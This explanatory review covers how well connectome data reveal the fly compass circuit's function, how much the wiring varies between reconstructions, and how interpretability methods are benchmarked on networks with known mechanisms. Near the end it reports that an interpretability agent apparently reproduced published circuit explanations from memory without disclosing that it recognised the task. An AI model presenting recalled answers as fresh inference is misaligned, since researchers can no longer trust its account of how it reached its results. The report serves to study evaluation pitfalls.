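Biswas and colleagues used the fly's synapse counts for the EPG and Δ7 neurons of the hemibrain. They first removed the unevenness in the counts by grouping each cell type into eight units and averaging over all eight rotations of the ring, which made the wiring exactly symmetric. They then assumed that synaptic strength is proportional to synapse count, with a different scale factor for each combination of sending and receiving cell type.

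This leaves four unknown numbers. If all Δ7 units are active, the total effect of the compass units on one another is

$$W^{\text{eff}} = \gamma_{EE}\,C_{EE} + \gamma_{EI}\,\gamma_{IE}\;C_{EI}\,(\mathbb{1}-\gamma_{II}\,C_{II})^{-1}\,C_{IE}$$

Each $C$ is a table of synapse counts, and each $\gamma$ is a scale factor. $E$ stands for EPG and $I$ for Δ7. In each pair of letters, the first is the receiving type and the second is the sending type. $\mathbb{1}$ is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct connections between compass units, and the second covers every route that passes through Δ7 neurons.

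The wiring can hold a continuous range of headings only if the effective weights sustain both the symmetric and the lopsided pattern described earlier. Biswas and colleagues searched for scale factors that meet this condition, keep the right units silent and make the bump stable. They found three types of solution, with eight, six or four active Δ7 units. In the type with eight, the scale factor for connections between Δ7 neurons has to be almost zero, so those connections would have almost no effect.

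In the other two solutions, some Δ7 units are silent, so the routes through them disappear. One compass unit may then have a working route to another but no working route back. The effective weights become asymmetric even though the synapse counts are perfectly symmetric. Weights inferred from activity in such a circuit would show irregularities that do not exist in its anatomy.

To compare the solutions with real activity, Biswas and colleagues imaged EPG neurons in four immobilised flies in darkness, at moments when the bump was nearly still. All three solutions fitted the recordings about equally well. This was not a very demanding test, because the bump's height and position and the baseline activity could change at every time point. But the solutions predict clearly different Δ7 activity, so recordings from Δ7 neurons could in principle distinguish them.

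Even those recordings would need an absolute scale. Only the product $\gamma_{EI}\gamma_{IE}$ appears in the equation, because every path through the Δ7 neurons includes both a connection in and a connection out. If the connections from EPG to Δ7 were twice as strong and those from Δ7 to EPG half as strong, Δ7 activity would double but the compass units would behave exactly as before. Units with the same threshold-linear response in an artificial network can be rescaled in the same way, which is another reason to be wary of comparing individual weights.

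Biswas and colleagues also tested how unusual the fly's wiring is. They generated 2,000 random sets of synapse counts with the same eight-fold symmetry, and about 15 percent could become symmetric ring attractors with suitable scale factors. When they varied the fly's own counts by up to about 90 percent, suitable scale factors almost always existed. They suggest the fly might compensate for small changes in its synapses by adjusting the strength of whole cell types, perhaps through neuromodulators.

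A tool that infers function from wiring, and reports a ring attractor whenever it can find scale factors that produce one, would report one for about 15 percent of these random wirings. The report would be correct about what the wiring can do, but the actual scale factors might differ from the ones the tool found. Because the varied counts stayed symmetric, the robustness result shows only that the strengths around the ring can change together. It does not show that a compass can tolerate the differences between compartments that real flies have.

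### Fitting the raw wiring

Duan, Dong and Fiete (2025) kept those differences in *From Synapses to Dynamics* by starting from the raw connectivity matrix of the fly's compass, which departs noticeably from an ideal ring. A connectome lacks parameters such as synaptic gains, thresholds and time constants, so they estimated these for whole cell types instead of for each neuron or synapse. To do this, they combined self-supervised learning, which derives its training signal from the data itself, with unsupervised learning, which uses no target outputs.

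The resulting network had continuous attractor dynamics and accurately integrated a range of turning speeds. This goes further than the work of Biswas and colleagues, who modeled how the circuit holds a heading but left a connectome-based account of turning for later work. Duan and colleagues also removed cell types from the simulated circuit to study each one's role, and examined how changes to the connectome affect the available solutions.

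Their result is good evidence that the fly's uneven wiring can support a working compass without separate tuning of every synapse. It is weaker evidence that wiring alone reveals function, because the result also depends on the learning objectives. Researchers studying the compass know which behaviour to aim for. With an unfamiliar network they would have to guess, and a flexible model might produce the behaviour they guessed even if the real circuit does something else. Even for the fly's compass, a heading objective may miss part of the function. Khona and Fiete point to evidence that the insect circuit may help track position in two dimensions, in which case its states need not be confined to a ring.

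Another question is how precisely the parameters have to be set. Duan and colleagues describe their network's attractor dynamics as robust, whereas *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* reports that changing all weights by 1 percent raised the heading error of its trained networks to between 10 and 28 degrees.

### The same wiring with different gains

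A wiring diagram can also be compatible with more than one mechanism for the same behaviour. In the cosine ring with shifters, the bump holds when $g_0 + 2s\cos\delta = 1$. A connectome gives the synapse counts among the compass units and in the loop through the shifters, but not the factors that turn counts into strengths. With $\delta = 45$ degrees and $\tau = 250$ milliseconds, both of these settings hold a heading equally well:

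| | Strong compass connections | Strong shifter loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gain among compass units, $g_0$ | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Strength of shifter loop, $s$ | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Top turning speed | 32 degrees per second | 183 degrees per second |
| Time for the bump to fall to 37 percent after shifters are silenced | 1.8 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

In the first circuit, the compass units remember the heading mostly by themselves, while in the second they depend on the shifters. Researchers disagree about which is true of the fly, and counting synapses cannot settle the question. The experiment in the last row could.

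The fly's visual system provides a real example. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024) describes a model built from the measured connections of 64 cell types in the fly's motion pathways. Training on a visual task set the neurons' unknown parameters, and the model predicted neural activity. But the wiring and the task together did not determine what one cell type, T4c, did. Liu (2026) points out in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that two groups of these trained models gave T4c opposite preferred directions of motion, although their average task errors were almost identical, at 5.297 and 5.316.

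Researchers often argue that wiring matters by showing that a model with the real connectome outperforms one with shuffled connections. They often tune the unmeasured parameters until the real wiring works and then reuse those parameters for the shuffled version, which gives the real wiring an advantage. Liu compared this practice with tuning each wiring separately, with and without limits set by independent physiological data.

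The choice can reverse the conclusion. In a model of the mushroom body, a learning centre in the fly's brain, memory accuracy was 0.09 higher with the real connections onto the output neurons than with shuffled ones, both under the usual practice and when each wiring had its own tuning. With the physiological limits, it was 0.09 lower with the real connections. Liu doesn't take this as evidence that the fly is badly wired, because the model with real wiring failed to learn at all when the mix of active cells matched the mix estimated from imaging, which means the model itself was inadequate under that condition.

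The compass gave a more stable result, as its real layout was necessary for a persistent bump in every comparison Liu tried. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* summarises an earlier comparison that is less clear. Networks trained on real compass wiring remembered a heading with a median error of 1.7 degrees. They did better than 29 of 30 networks with random rewiring, but only 24 of 30 when the rewiring preserved each neuron's number of connections, and this second advantage was not statistically established. The results may differ because training can compensate for poor wiring if enough parameters are free. The compass wiring constrains the function, but the strength of the constraint depends on what a modeller can adjust.

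A trained artificial network does not have this gap, because its file contains every weight and bias, and researchers know its time constant and firing-rate curve. A tool that uses only the recurrent weights therefore leaves out information that fly researchers would like to have. Recognising the mechanism is still difficult with a complete description, and fly researchers have to do it with an incomplete one.

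### How many neurons to record

Recording some of a circuit's neurons can supply part of what its connectome leaves out. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much recording this takes. They simulated pairs of networks, each with a "teacher" that stands for the brain and a "student" that stands for the researcher's model of it. The student has the teacher's connections but not the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as gains and biases. They adjusted these properties in the student until it reproduced the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the others. One teacher used the connectome of the adult fly's compass, and another used a movement circuit from the fly larva.

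Recording a few neurons was enough to predict the rest well above chance. The minimum number needed depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity (the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it), not on the number of neurons in the network. Without the connectome, the student failed to predict the unrecorded neurons. The fitted model in which Qian and colleagues found a false line attractor also had no wiring to constrain it.

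The linear cosine ring illustrates why size matters so little. Its activity is always a mixture of two patterns, the cosine and the sine. If the neuron that prefers 0 degrees has an activity of 0.87 and the one that prefers 90 degrees has 0.5, the bump must have a height of 1 and peak at 30 degrees. The neuron that prefers 45 degrees must then have an activity of 0.97, whether the ring contains 8 neurons or 800. This example assumes that all the gains are known, but the student also has to estimate them, so it needs data in which the activity changes over time. A bump with sharper edges would also combine more than two patterns.

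Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory also estimates which neurons to record next to improve the predictions most. In the cosine ring, a second neuron directly opposite the first would add nothing, because its activity is always the negative of the first neuron's. A neuron 90 degrees away would supply the missing component of the heading.

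## How far the measured wiring can be trusted as the correct answer

In Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's simulations, the student network had exactly the teacher's connections, but a real fly's connections are known only approximately. Researchers build a connectome from images of one animal's brain. Software traces the neurons and detects synapses, people correct the tracing, and someone decides how many synapses two neurons must share to count as connected. Each step can change the wiring diagram used as the correct answer.

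### Nine diagrams of one circuit

Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, measured the size of these changes. They extracted the compass from the connectomes of four flies (the hemibrain, FlyWire, the male CNS and BANC). Each version had between 409 and 434 neurons, including the ring neurons that carry visual input. For three of the flies, they added five more versions, each of which changed one step in reconstructing the same animal.

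They compared the versions by the angles that connections span. For each pathway, such as EPG to PEN, they sorted the connections into eight bins according to how far round the compass the receiving neuron lies from the sending one. They then calculated the fraction of the pathway's synapses in each bin. If $m_p^a$ and $m_p^b$ are the lists of fractions for pathway $p$ in versions $a$ and $b$, the distance between the versions is

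$$d(a,b) = \frac{\sum_p w_p \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{8} |m^a_{p,k} - m^b_{p,k}|}{\sum_p w_p}$$

The weight $w_p$ is the pathway's share of the input to the receiving cells. For a single pathway, the distance is the fraction of synapses that would have to move to another bin for the two versions to match. If one version has 60 percent of its synapses in one bin and 40 percent in the next, and the other has 50 percent in each, the distance is 0.1.

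| What changed | Distance |
|---|---|
| Filtering of weak connections, same fly | 0.022 and 0.038 |
| Random removal of 10 percent of connections, same fly | 0.032 |
| Proofreading release, same fly | 0.000 and 0.104 |
| Synapse detector, same fly | 0.084 and 0.090 |
| The fly | 0.108 to 0.212 |

Changing only the synapse detector changed the measured wiring by 78 to 83 percent of the smallest difference between two flies. On three other distance measures, the figure ranged from 56 to 115 percent. Proofreading made no difference in the male CNS, where people had finished correcting this circuit before the earlier release, but it made a large difference in BANC.

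The detector result comes from one fly and compares an older detector with a newer one. Yu, Bae and colleagues built the newer one (*New Synapse Detection in the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, 2025) because the older one had trouble with certain neurons, such as those with dark interiors. The newer detector was much more accurate in the difficult regions they tested and about equally accurate in the easier ones. Some of the distance between the two detectors' results may therefore reflect errors that have since been corrected. The distances between flies are also hard to interpret because they combine biological and technical differences in proportions nobody yet knows, and only one pair of flies came from the same family of reconstruction methods.

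This measure is also lenient, since it ignores the total number of synapses. Skilled observers typically find over 40 percent more synapses with some types of electron microscopy than with others. A uniform loss of synapses would leave the distance at zero but change every weight in a model that used the raw counts.

Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, compared connections across the brain in three hemispheres, the hemibrain and the two halves of FlyWire. If two cell types shared more than ten synapses in one hemisphere, the connection appeared in the other two over 90 percent of the time. A single-synapse connection in the hemibrain had only a 42 percent chance of appearing in a given FlyWire hemisphere. Synapse counts varied a lot even for strong connections. Those with 30 synapses in the hemibrain averaged 29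 in FlyWire, but a quarter had fewer than 13. Schlegel and colleagues simulated reconstruction errors and concluded that technical noise alone could explain differences of up to 30 percent.

### Training a network on each diagram

Yad and Nabila trained networks built from the wiring of each of the four flies to find out whether such differences matter for function. Each connection's weight was its synapse count times a trainable gain, and cell type fixed the weight's sign. Some networks had one gain per neuron and others had one per cell type. Training also adjusted the biases and the connections that carried the cue in and the heading out. Each network received a heading for five steps and then had to remember it without further input.

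Of 40 networks, 36 learned the task, with errors of 0.3 to 1.6 degrees after 40 steps. In 31 of the 36, the activity formed a ring according to persistent homology, and disturbances off the ring faded at least five times faster than those along it. Time advances in discrete steps here, so the neutral direction of a perfect ring has a multiplier of one instead of an eigenvalue of zero, meaning a disturbance along the ring stays the same size from step to step. For each fly and type of gain, the median multiplier was between 0.998 and 1.014. At 0.998, 92 percent of a disturbance remains after 40 steps.

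These networks performed similarly on the training task but differed when they had to remember for longer. After 200 steps, the error was 2 to 5 degrees in networks with a gain for every neuron and 9 to 21 degrees in those with one gain per cell type. The extra gains probably let training compensate for more of the wiring's unevenness.

All the networks tested had the fragility mentioned earlier. Changing all weights by 1 percent caused errors of 10 to 28 degrees, and changing them by 2 percent caused errors of 21 to 51 degrees. Unlike the symmetric linear ring, these networks have uneven wiring and constant biases, so a bump that shrinks or grows can also turn.

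A seemingly minor difference in the wiring diagram did even more damage. One version of the male CNS omits about 19 percent of the connections in another version of the same fly, and all the omitted connections are weak. The two versions agree on every connection they share, and the distance between them is only 0.022. But networks trained on the filtered version had errors of 13 to 74 degrees when Yad and Nabila restored the weak connections.

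The 30 percent uncertainty in synapse counts does not by itself rule out modelling these networks, even though their tolerance is 1 percent, because independent errors partly cancel. If each of 900 equally strong connections had an independent error of 30 percent, their sum would be wrong by only about 1 percent. But a detector that overlooks one kind of synapse makes errors in the same direction, and these do not cancel.

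### Moving a trained network to another fly

Yad and Nabila then matched the neurons of each pair of flies by cell type and compass position, and moved each network's trained parameters onto another fly's wiring. The median error for every pair was between 82 and 92 degrees, and random guessing would give 90. The matching did not cause these errors, because a network put through the same procedure on its own wiring worked as before. Rescaling all the weights by the best common factor barely reduced the error.

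Given the 1 percent result, this failure is weak evidence about whether flies' compasses work differently from one another, because any wiring change larger than a network's tolerance would break the network. Yad and Nabila had predicted that more distant wiring would cause larger errors, but they could not detect this trend because nearly every transfer failed completely.

They therefore trained more robust networks by randomly varying the weights, deleting synapses and disturbing the activity during training. As the noise increased, the networks' error on their own wiring rose from 0.6 degrees to 7.9, 11.7 and 21.4, while their error after a 5 percent reduction of all weights fell from 67 degrees to 46, 25 and 22. At the intermediate noise level, the transfer error between the male CNS and the hemibrain fell from 79 to 53 degrees. Transfers involving FlyWire or BANC stayed close to chance.

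Next, they took networks trained at the intermediate noise level and refitted about 30 cell-type gains after each transfer, leaving everything else fixed.

| Difference between the two wirings | Median error before refitting | Median error after refitting | Transfers with an error below 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, same fly | 45 degrees | 8 degrees | 92 percent |
| Synapse detector, same fly | 83 degrees | 61 degrees | 33 percent |
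| Different fly | 88 degrees | 57 degrees | 21 percent |

Refitting corrected the errors caused by filtering, but usually not those caused by a new detector or a new fly. The errors that remained after those two changes did not differ significantly from each other. They grew with the distance between the wirings, regardless of what caused that distance. This analysis was exploratory. It does not contradict Biswas and colleagues' finding that a few scale factors can turn fly wiring into a ring attractor, because they fitted each connectome from scratch, whereas most of the parameters here still came from another wiring.

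### Shuffled wiring that holds a heading

In a pilot experiment on the male CNS, Yad and Nabila also trained networks on shuffled wiring that preserved each neuron's number of connections. With a separate gain for each neuron, the most heavily shuffled wiring, in which 70 percent of connections were moved, held headings about as well as the real wiring, with errors of 4 to 7 degrees after 200 steps compared with 4 to 5. With one gain per cell type, the same shuffled wiring did better than the real wiring, with errors of 4 to 9 degrees compared with about 18. Lightly shuffled wiring did worse than either, perhaps because the shuffle broke the original ring without leaving a useful alternative.

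These heavily shuffled networks produced the distorted loops mentioned earlier, which persistent homology did not classify as rings. The distance of a loop from its centre varied by 50 to 54 percent, compared with 17 percent for the real wiring, but nearly all the activity still lay in two dimensions. Yad and Nabila added other measures of shape to detect such loops. Someone who relied on persistent homology alone might have concluded that these networks had no circular memory, even though their outputs showed that they stored headings all the way round the circle.

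All these results concern holding a heading. The networks received no turning signal, and the planned turning tests did not take place. An earlier study by Yad included turning, and all 30 shuffled circuits integrated better than the real one. But the simulation sent the same turning signal to every PEN neuron, whereas the fly's two groups of these neurons respond to opposite turns, so the comparison is weak evidence about the fly's compass.

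### Three ways to compare real and shuffled wiring

Liu kept one reconstruction fixed and varied its unmeasured parameters. The three ways of tuning them, mentioned earlier, answer different questions.

| Protocol | How the modeller chooses the parameters | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tuning | Tune them until the real wiring works, then reuse them for the shuffled wiring | Do parameters that suit one wiring also suit another? |
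| Separate tuning | Search separately for each wiring and compare the averages of the five best settings | Which wiring performs better at its best? |
| Constrained tuning | Search separately, but only among settings that independent measurements allow | Which wiring performs better with parameters the animal could have? |

Shared tuning favours the real wiring even when wiring makes no difference. Suppose real and shuffled circuits score equally well on average, and a modeller keeps only the settings where the real circuit scored highly. Some of those scores were high by luck, and the shuffled circuit has no reason to be equally lucky at the same settings. For normally distributed scores, Liu derived the size of the false advantage:

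$$\text{bias} = \sigma(1-\rho)\,\frac{\phi(\alpha)}{p}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $\rho$ is the correlation between the two circuits' scores, and $p$ is the fraction of settings that the modeller keeps. The cutoff $\alpha$ is measured in standard deviations above the mean, and $\phi$ is the standard normal density. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.5$, keeping the best 42 percent of settings creates a false advantage of 0.09, and keeping the best 10 percent creates one of 0.18.

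Liu checked this with a placebo test, which compared two circuits shuffled in the same way and labelled one of them "real". In the compass model, the label alone gave that circuit an average advantage of 0.09 when the PEN connections were shuffled and 0.18 when the Δ7 outputs were shuffled.

The result can also depend on the choice of shuffled control. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, found that the fly's visual wiring lost its advantage over random wiring when the controls kept each neuron's number of connections and all networks started from the same kind of random weights. This result held for five rewired networks, but only for very short training. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, tested real wiring as a starting point for simulated evolution and found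 that the result depended on what the controls preserved where the network meets its sensory inputs and motor outputs.

### The compass under these protocols

Liu's compass model uses 155 neurons from FlyWire and leaves out the ring neurons. Six parameters set the strengths of excitation and inhibition, the background drive, two time constants and the noise. Liu tried 400 combinations of these parameters on the real wiring and on several altered versions. Two kinds of full rewiring preserved each neuron's number of connections. The targeted shuffles changed only the PEN connections or the Δ7 outputs. The memory score is the cosine of the heading error, or zero if the activity bump dies or spreads out. The integration score is the strength of the correlation between the turning signal and the bump's movement.

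| Wiring | Settings that hold a bump | Memory score, separate tuning | Integration score, separate tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 42 percent | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| PEN connections shuffled | 10 percent | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Δ7 outputs shuffled | 5 percent | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Fully rewired | 0 percent | below 0.29 | below 0.02 |

No fully rewired circuit held a bump at any of the 400 settings. When Liu restricted the rewiring to swaps between neighbouring neurons, which left about half the connections unchanged, the real wiring still had better memory at every setting where its bump persisted.

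The targeted shuffles did less damage, and the amount depended strongly on how the circuits were tuned. Shuffling the Δ7 outputs lowered the memory score by 0.42 with shared tuning but by 0.13 with separate tuning. The real wiring integrated clearly better than the targeted shuffles in just under half of the settings where its bump persisted. The shuffled PEN circuits did clearly better than the real wiring in 9 percent of these settings, and the shuffled Δ7 circuits in 3 percent.

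This integration score overstated how well the shuffled circuits worked, because a bump that turned the wrong way could also score well. Liu found that the real circuit turned its bump in the direction expected from its anatomy in 86 percent of the runs in which it integrated. The shuffled circuits did so in 51 and 55 percent of theirs, which is close to chance. The arrangement of PEN and Δ7 connections therefore matters more for turning the bump the right way than for moving it at all.

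The compass's real wiring passed the first two protocols. The third, constrained tuning, was not possible for the compass because no independent measurements limit the six parameters. In the mushroom body, the third protocol reversed the result.

### Why a robust layout can have fragile weights

The two studies' results seem to conflict. Full rewiring always destroyed the memory in Liu's model, yet heavily shuffled networks remembered headings in the pilot by Yad and Nabila. Liu's model was less flexible, with six parameters varied for the whole circuit, whereas training in the pilot set at least one gain for every cell type, along with biases and a readout. Liu also required a localised bump, but Yad and Nabila required only a correct output, so a network with a distorted loop could pass their test and fail Liu's. The results suggest that the real layout makes a bump easy to obtain with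 simple physiology, but that a flexible model can remember headings without that layout.

The other apparent conflict is that the real wiring worked across a wide range of gains in Liu's model but failed after a 1 percent change in the trained networks. Liu's neurons have a maximum firing rate, which can stabilise the height of a bump, while those in the trained networks do not. More importantly, Liu's memory score tolerates large errors. Suppose a bump always settled at the nearest of $k$ evenly spaced headings. The average cosine of its error would be

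$$\frac{\sin(\pi/k)}{\pi/k}$$

which is 0.90 for four headings and 0.97 for eight. The real circuit's score of 0.88 is therefore compatible with only four stable headings. Liu's result supports the claim that the layout sustains a bump, but not that it sustains a nearly continuous ring. The trained networks had nearly continuous rings, and it was this precision that a small change of weights destroyed.

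Flies may not have such precision either. Yad and Nabila analysed recordings from 15 flies and found that after 40 seconds in darkness, the bump had typically drifted about 6.4 radians from the true heading, roughly a full turn. Most of this drift could come from errors in tracking turns. In nine of the flies, drift while the fly was not turning was not clearly larger in darkness than with a bright visual cue. These data do not show how close the fly's compass comes to a continuous ring, so they don't justify requiring one of a model.

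### Which features of the fly's circuit can count as correct

A wiring feature should be part of the reference answer only if it recurs across flies and reconstructions, and if the compass depends on it across a range of values for the unmeasured parameters. Otherwise, a tool could lose points because its findings differ from a synapse detector's output or a modeller's choice of gains.

| Feature | Fair to score? | Reason |
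|---|---|---|
| Order of the compass neurons around a ring | Yes | Wiring alone recovers the order in both flies with independent labels, and full rewiring abolishes the bump |
| Two groups of shifters with opposite offsets | Yes | Anatomy, recordings and stimulation agree, and shuffled circuits often turn the wrong way |
| Inhibition that keeps the bump localised | Yes, but not its exact shape | Shuffling Δ7 outputs usually abolishes the bump, but ring neurons probably contribute as well |
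| Strong connections between cell types | Yes, as present or absent | Connections of more than ten synapses usually recur |
| Weak connections | No | They depend on the filter, the detector and the fly |
| Individual weights | No | Differences of up to 30 percent in synapse counts may be technical, and counts are not strengths |
| Gains of neurons or cell types | No | Nobody has measured them, and fitted values often fail on another reconstruction |
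| Number of stable headings | No | Small changes of weight can alter it, and the fly's number is unknown |
| Whether compass neurons or a loop through the shifters hold the bump | Not from wiring | The answer depends on the gains, so it needs perturbation experiments |

Synapse counts contain some information about connection strength. *Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila* (Barnes, Bonnéry and Cardona, 2022) found that in fly larvae, the number of synapses between two neurons accurately predicts their total contact area, which correlates with strength. This could justify scoring a method on large differences, such as whether one pathway is much stronger than another of the same kind, but not on whether it recovers a weight to within 10 percent. Two neurons with no connection in FlyWire could still have an electrical one, because the automatic detection described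 in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) covers only chemical synapses.

Even the features marked "yes" are correct answers only about the fly. If a tool reported a round ring in the heavily shuffled networks of Yad and Nabila, its report would match the fly but be wrong about those networks.

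## Networks with a built-in mechanism, and what a fair test would contain

Networks with a built-in mechanism provide the most certain reference answers, but they can be unrealistic. For example, the tool Tracr compiles programs into transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and Gupta and colleagues point out that most of the resulting weights and activations are zero. A method could work on such a sparse network and still fail on an ordinary trained one.

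### Training a network to contain a known circuit

InterpBench, the collection of 86 transformers that Gupta and colleagues released, is a compromise between compiled and trained networks. For 85 of them, they started from a short program. For the last one, they used a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They assigned each step of the program to a part of a new network, then trained the network to minimise the sum of three penalties:

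$$L = L_{\text{output}} + L_{\text{swap}} + w\,L_{\text{strict}}$$

The first term penalises wrong answers. The second uses the interchange test, in which copying an assigned part's activity from a run on another input should change the output exactly as the corresponding copy would change the program's output. The third penalises any change in the output after the same kind of copy into a part with no assigned step. The weight $w$ was between 0.4 and 10 for the 16 networks in the main evaluation.

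Gupta and colleagues added the third term to an existing training method. Suppose the program computes $3x+2$ and only one of a network's three parts should do the calculation. Without the third term, the network can give perfect answers and pass every swap test even though the other two parts also influence the output. This happened when Gupta and colleagues left the term out, and largely stopped when they included it.

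The planted circuits may still be imperfect. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activity with zeros instead of activity from another input, some parts outside the circuit affected the output. They say the circuits may be "not entirely true", but also that many researchers consider this test unreliable.

ACDC finds circuits by removing connections and restoring those whose removal changes the output, whereas subnetwork probing uses gradients to learn which parts to keep. An earlier comparison based on circuits found by people found no clear difference between the two methods, but ACDC was clearly better on InterpBench, where the circuits are known (p ≈ 0.0004). Part of this advantage may come from the way Gupta and colleagues trained the InterpBench networks, which left unusually small gradients.

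InterpBench networks are small, and each runs only one algorithm. Their answer key lists the parts that matter and the connections between them. It doesn't cover loops of stable states or slow drift, so a heading network can test abilities that InterpBench does not.

### When the better circuit gets the lower score

Geng and colleagues tested the faithfulness score on networks that included ten from InterpBench. In each reference circuit, they replaced anywhere from one component to 75 percent of the components with others, keeping the circuit the same size. They then checked whether the circuit with the higher score also agreed more often with the full model on 100 new prompts.

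When signals from outside the circuit were replaced with signals from other prompts, the worse of two edited circuits scored higher in 0.7 to 16.3 percent of pairs, depending on the InterpBench network. Replacing the signals with zeros raised this share to about 70 percent in two networks. In one of these networks, edited circuits outscored the known circuit in 72 percent of comparisons, although they matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

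Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to what they call context distortion, in which the test replaces some of the inputs that the circuit computes from. They selected 100 pairs of circuits with a persistent error and restored some of the normal signals without changing either circuit. The better circuit then scored higher in 96 of the pairs.

A heading network could have the same problem. In the intact cosine ring with weak shifters, the compass units supply 86 percent of the gain that holds the bump. A faithfulness test of the compass units alone has to replace the shifters' activity. If the test sets that activity to zero, the bump fades with a time constant of 1.8 seconds. If it uses constant activity from a trial at another heading, the bump gradually moves to that heading. Either result could be mistaken for evidence that the compass units store nothing.

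### Tiny networks that nobody can fully explain

*AlgZoo* is a collection of small recurrent networks and transformers that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) trained on simple algorithmic tasks, without planting circuits in them. The networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters. In the family ARC has studied longest, a recurrent network takes a sequence of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest.

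| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5 percent | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3 percent | Partial |

ARC's high standard for an explanation is that it should let someone estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights instead of running it on examples. For practical purposes, this estimate should be at least as good as one from random test runs that use the same amount of compute.

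In the 432-parameter network, ARC's researchers found several units that track the largest number so far, some of them leaving out certain inputs. They used this idea to build a 22-unit network that solves the task with 99 percent accuracy. But they could not match most of the trained network's 16 units to units in the one they built, so they did not know whether the trained network uses the same mechanism. Readers then explained more of the trained network. One found a formula that fits the activity of four units with $R^2 = 0.992$, but said this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standard.

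The heading network of Cueva and colleagues has about 10,500 trainable parameters, 24 times as many as ARC's network, yet it seems much better understood. This is partly because its units form a regular ring, so one description covers dozens of them. But researchers have also held the explanation to a lower standard. An equivalent of ARC's standard would be to predict from the weights how far the reported heading drifts on average during a 12.5-second trial. The drift equation for the uneven ring made such a prediction, giving an average error of 9 degrees.

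### Equal accuracy and different circuits

In their work on certifying mechanisms, He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd or even). All 30 reached 100 percent accuracy. He and colleagues then looked for the smallest group of units that carries the parity by applying the interchange test to every possible group. A group passed if the network continued with the copied parity more than 90 percent of the time.

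Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. Networks that behave perfectly can therefore have different circuits, even with only six units and a variable with two values. The exact counts depend on the 90 percent threshold, since a group of units that succeeds 89 percent of the time doesn't count. In some networks, the number of units needed changed during training while accuracy stayed the same.

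He and colleagues also worked out when a limited number of experiments can establish a claim about a mechanism. Consider all the mechanisms that would make the claim false. If one of them would give the same results in every experiment the researcher can do, no amount of data will settle the question. If even the hardest one to rule out would give measurably different results, the claim can be certified, and the average number of trials $n$ has a lower limit:

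$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of certifying a false claim, and $D^*$ is the average information per trial against the alternative that is hardest to rule out. He and colleagues built a recurrent network and a one-way chain that produce identical outputs at a chosen delay. Input–output tests at that delay cannot distinguish them ($D^* = 0$), but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

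We can also use the formula to choose a test for a compass. Suppose a perfect ring attractor holds a bump of height 1, and each height measurement has a typical error of 0.5. For a difference $d$ in height, each measurement then gives $2d^2$ units of information. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the limit is $1.5/d^2$ measurements.

| Alternative to rule out | When to measure after removing the heading signal | Minimum average number of measurements |
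|---|---|---|
| Input relay with a time constant of 100 milliseconds | 0.5 seconds | 2 |
| Leaky memory with a time constant of 10 seconds | 0.5 seconds | About 630 |
| Leaky memory with a time constant of 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 4 |

Waiting longer takes much less work here than adding repetitions. But no finite experiment can certify that a network holds its bump forever, because a leak could always be too slow to detect. A researcher could instead certify that the bump keeps more than 90 percent of its height for ten seconds. If the bump actually loses no height, this would take at least 150 measurements.

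### Separating recall from inference

The head-direction circuit is also famous, so someone who hears that a network tracks heading may expect a ring with shifters before looking at any evidence. A language model may have been trained on many papers about this mechanism.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious this problem can be. The researchers used Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.1 to build an agent that designs experiments to work out what a circuit's components do. On six tasks that people had already analysed, its explanations looked competitive with the published ones. But when the researchers asked the model directly about one well-known circuit, it listed the components and their functions from memory. During the analysis, it had not mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use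 the original paper's terms.

Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent used its evidence at all by mixing the experimental results with scrambled versions of them. Performance fell substantially once the scrambled results made up more than 70 percent of the mixture, so recall alone did not explain the agent's success. Performance hardly fell at lower levels, either because the agent remembered the answer or because it could still detect the pattern.

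The published answers can also be doubtful. One described a component as attending to the previous word, but in a wider check of 150 texts, Haklay and colleagues found that it attended most to the previous token (a word or part of one) only 42 percent of the time. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained an agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small, treating similar human findings as ground truth. Khadka also checked that removing each circuit destroyed the behaviour and that random circuits of the same size did not reproduce it. These checks show that a circuit matters to the behaviour, but not that its published description is correct.

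Yin and Cardona (2026), in *Neural circuit function inference with LLMs*, used name-masking to separate recall from inference. They gave an open-weight language model the connections of a fly cell type and descriptions of what related cell types do, and asked what the cell type's function was. They left out any known function of the cell type itself, then measured how similar the model's answer was to a summary of published findings. Two other versions of the prompt served as controls:

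| Version | Name of the cell type in question | Names of other cell types | Descriptions of known functions | Scores lower than with the full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall control | Real | Masked | Removed | 77 percent |
| Inference control | Masked | Masked | Included | 41 percent |

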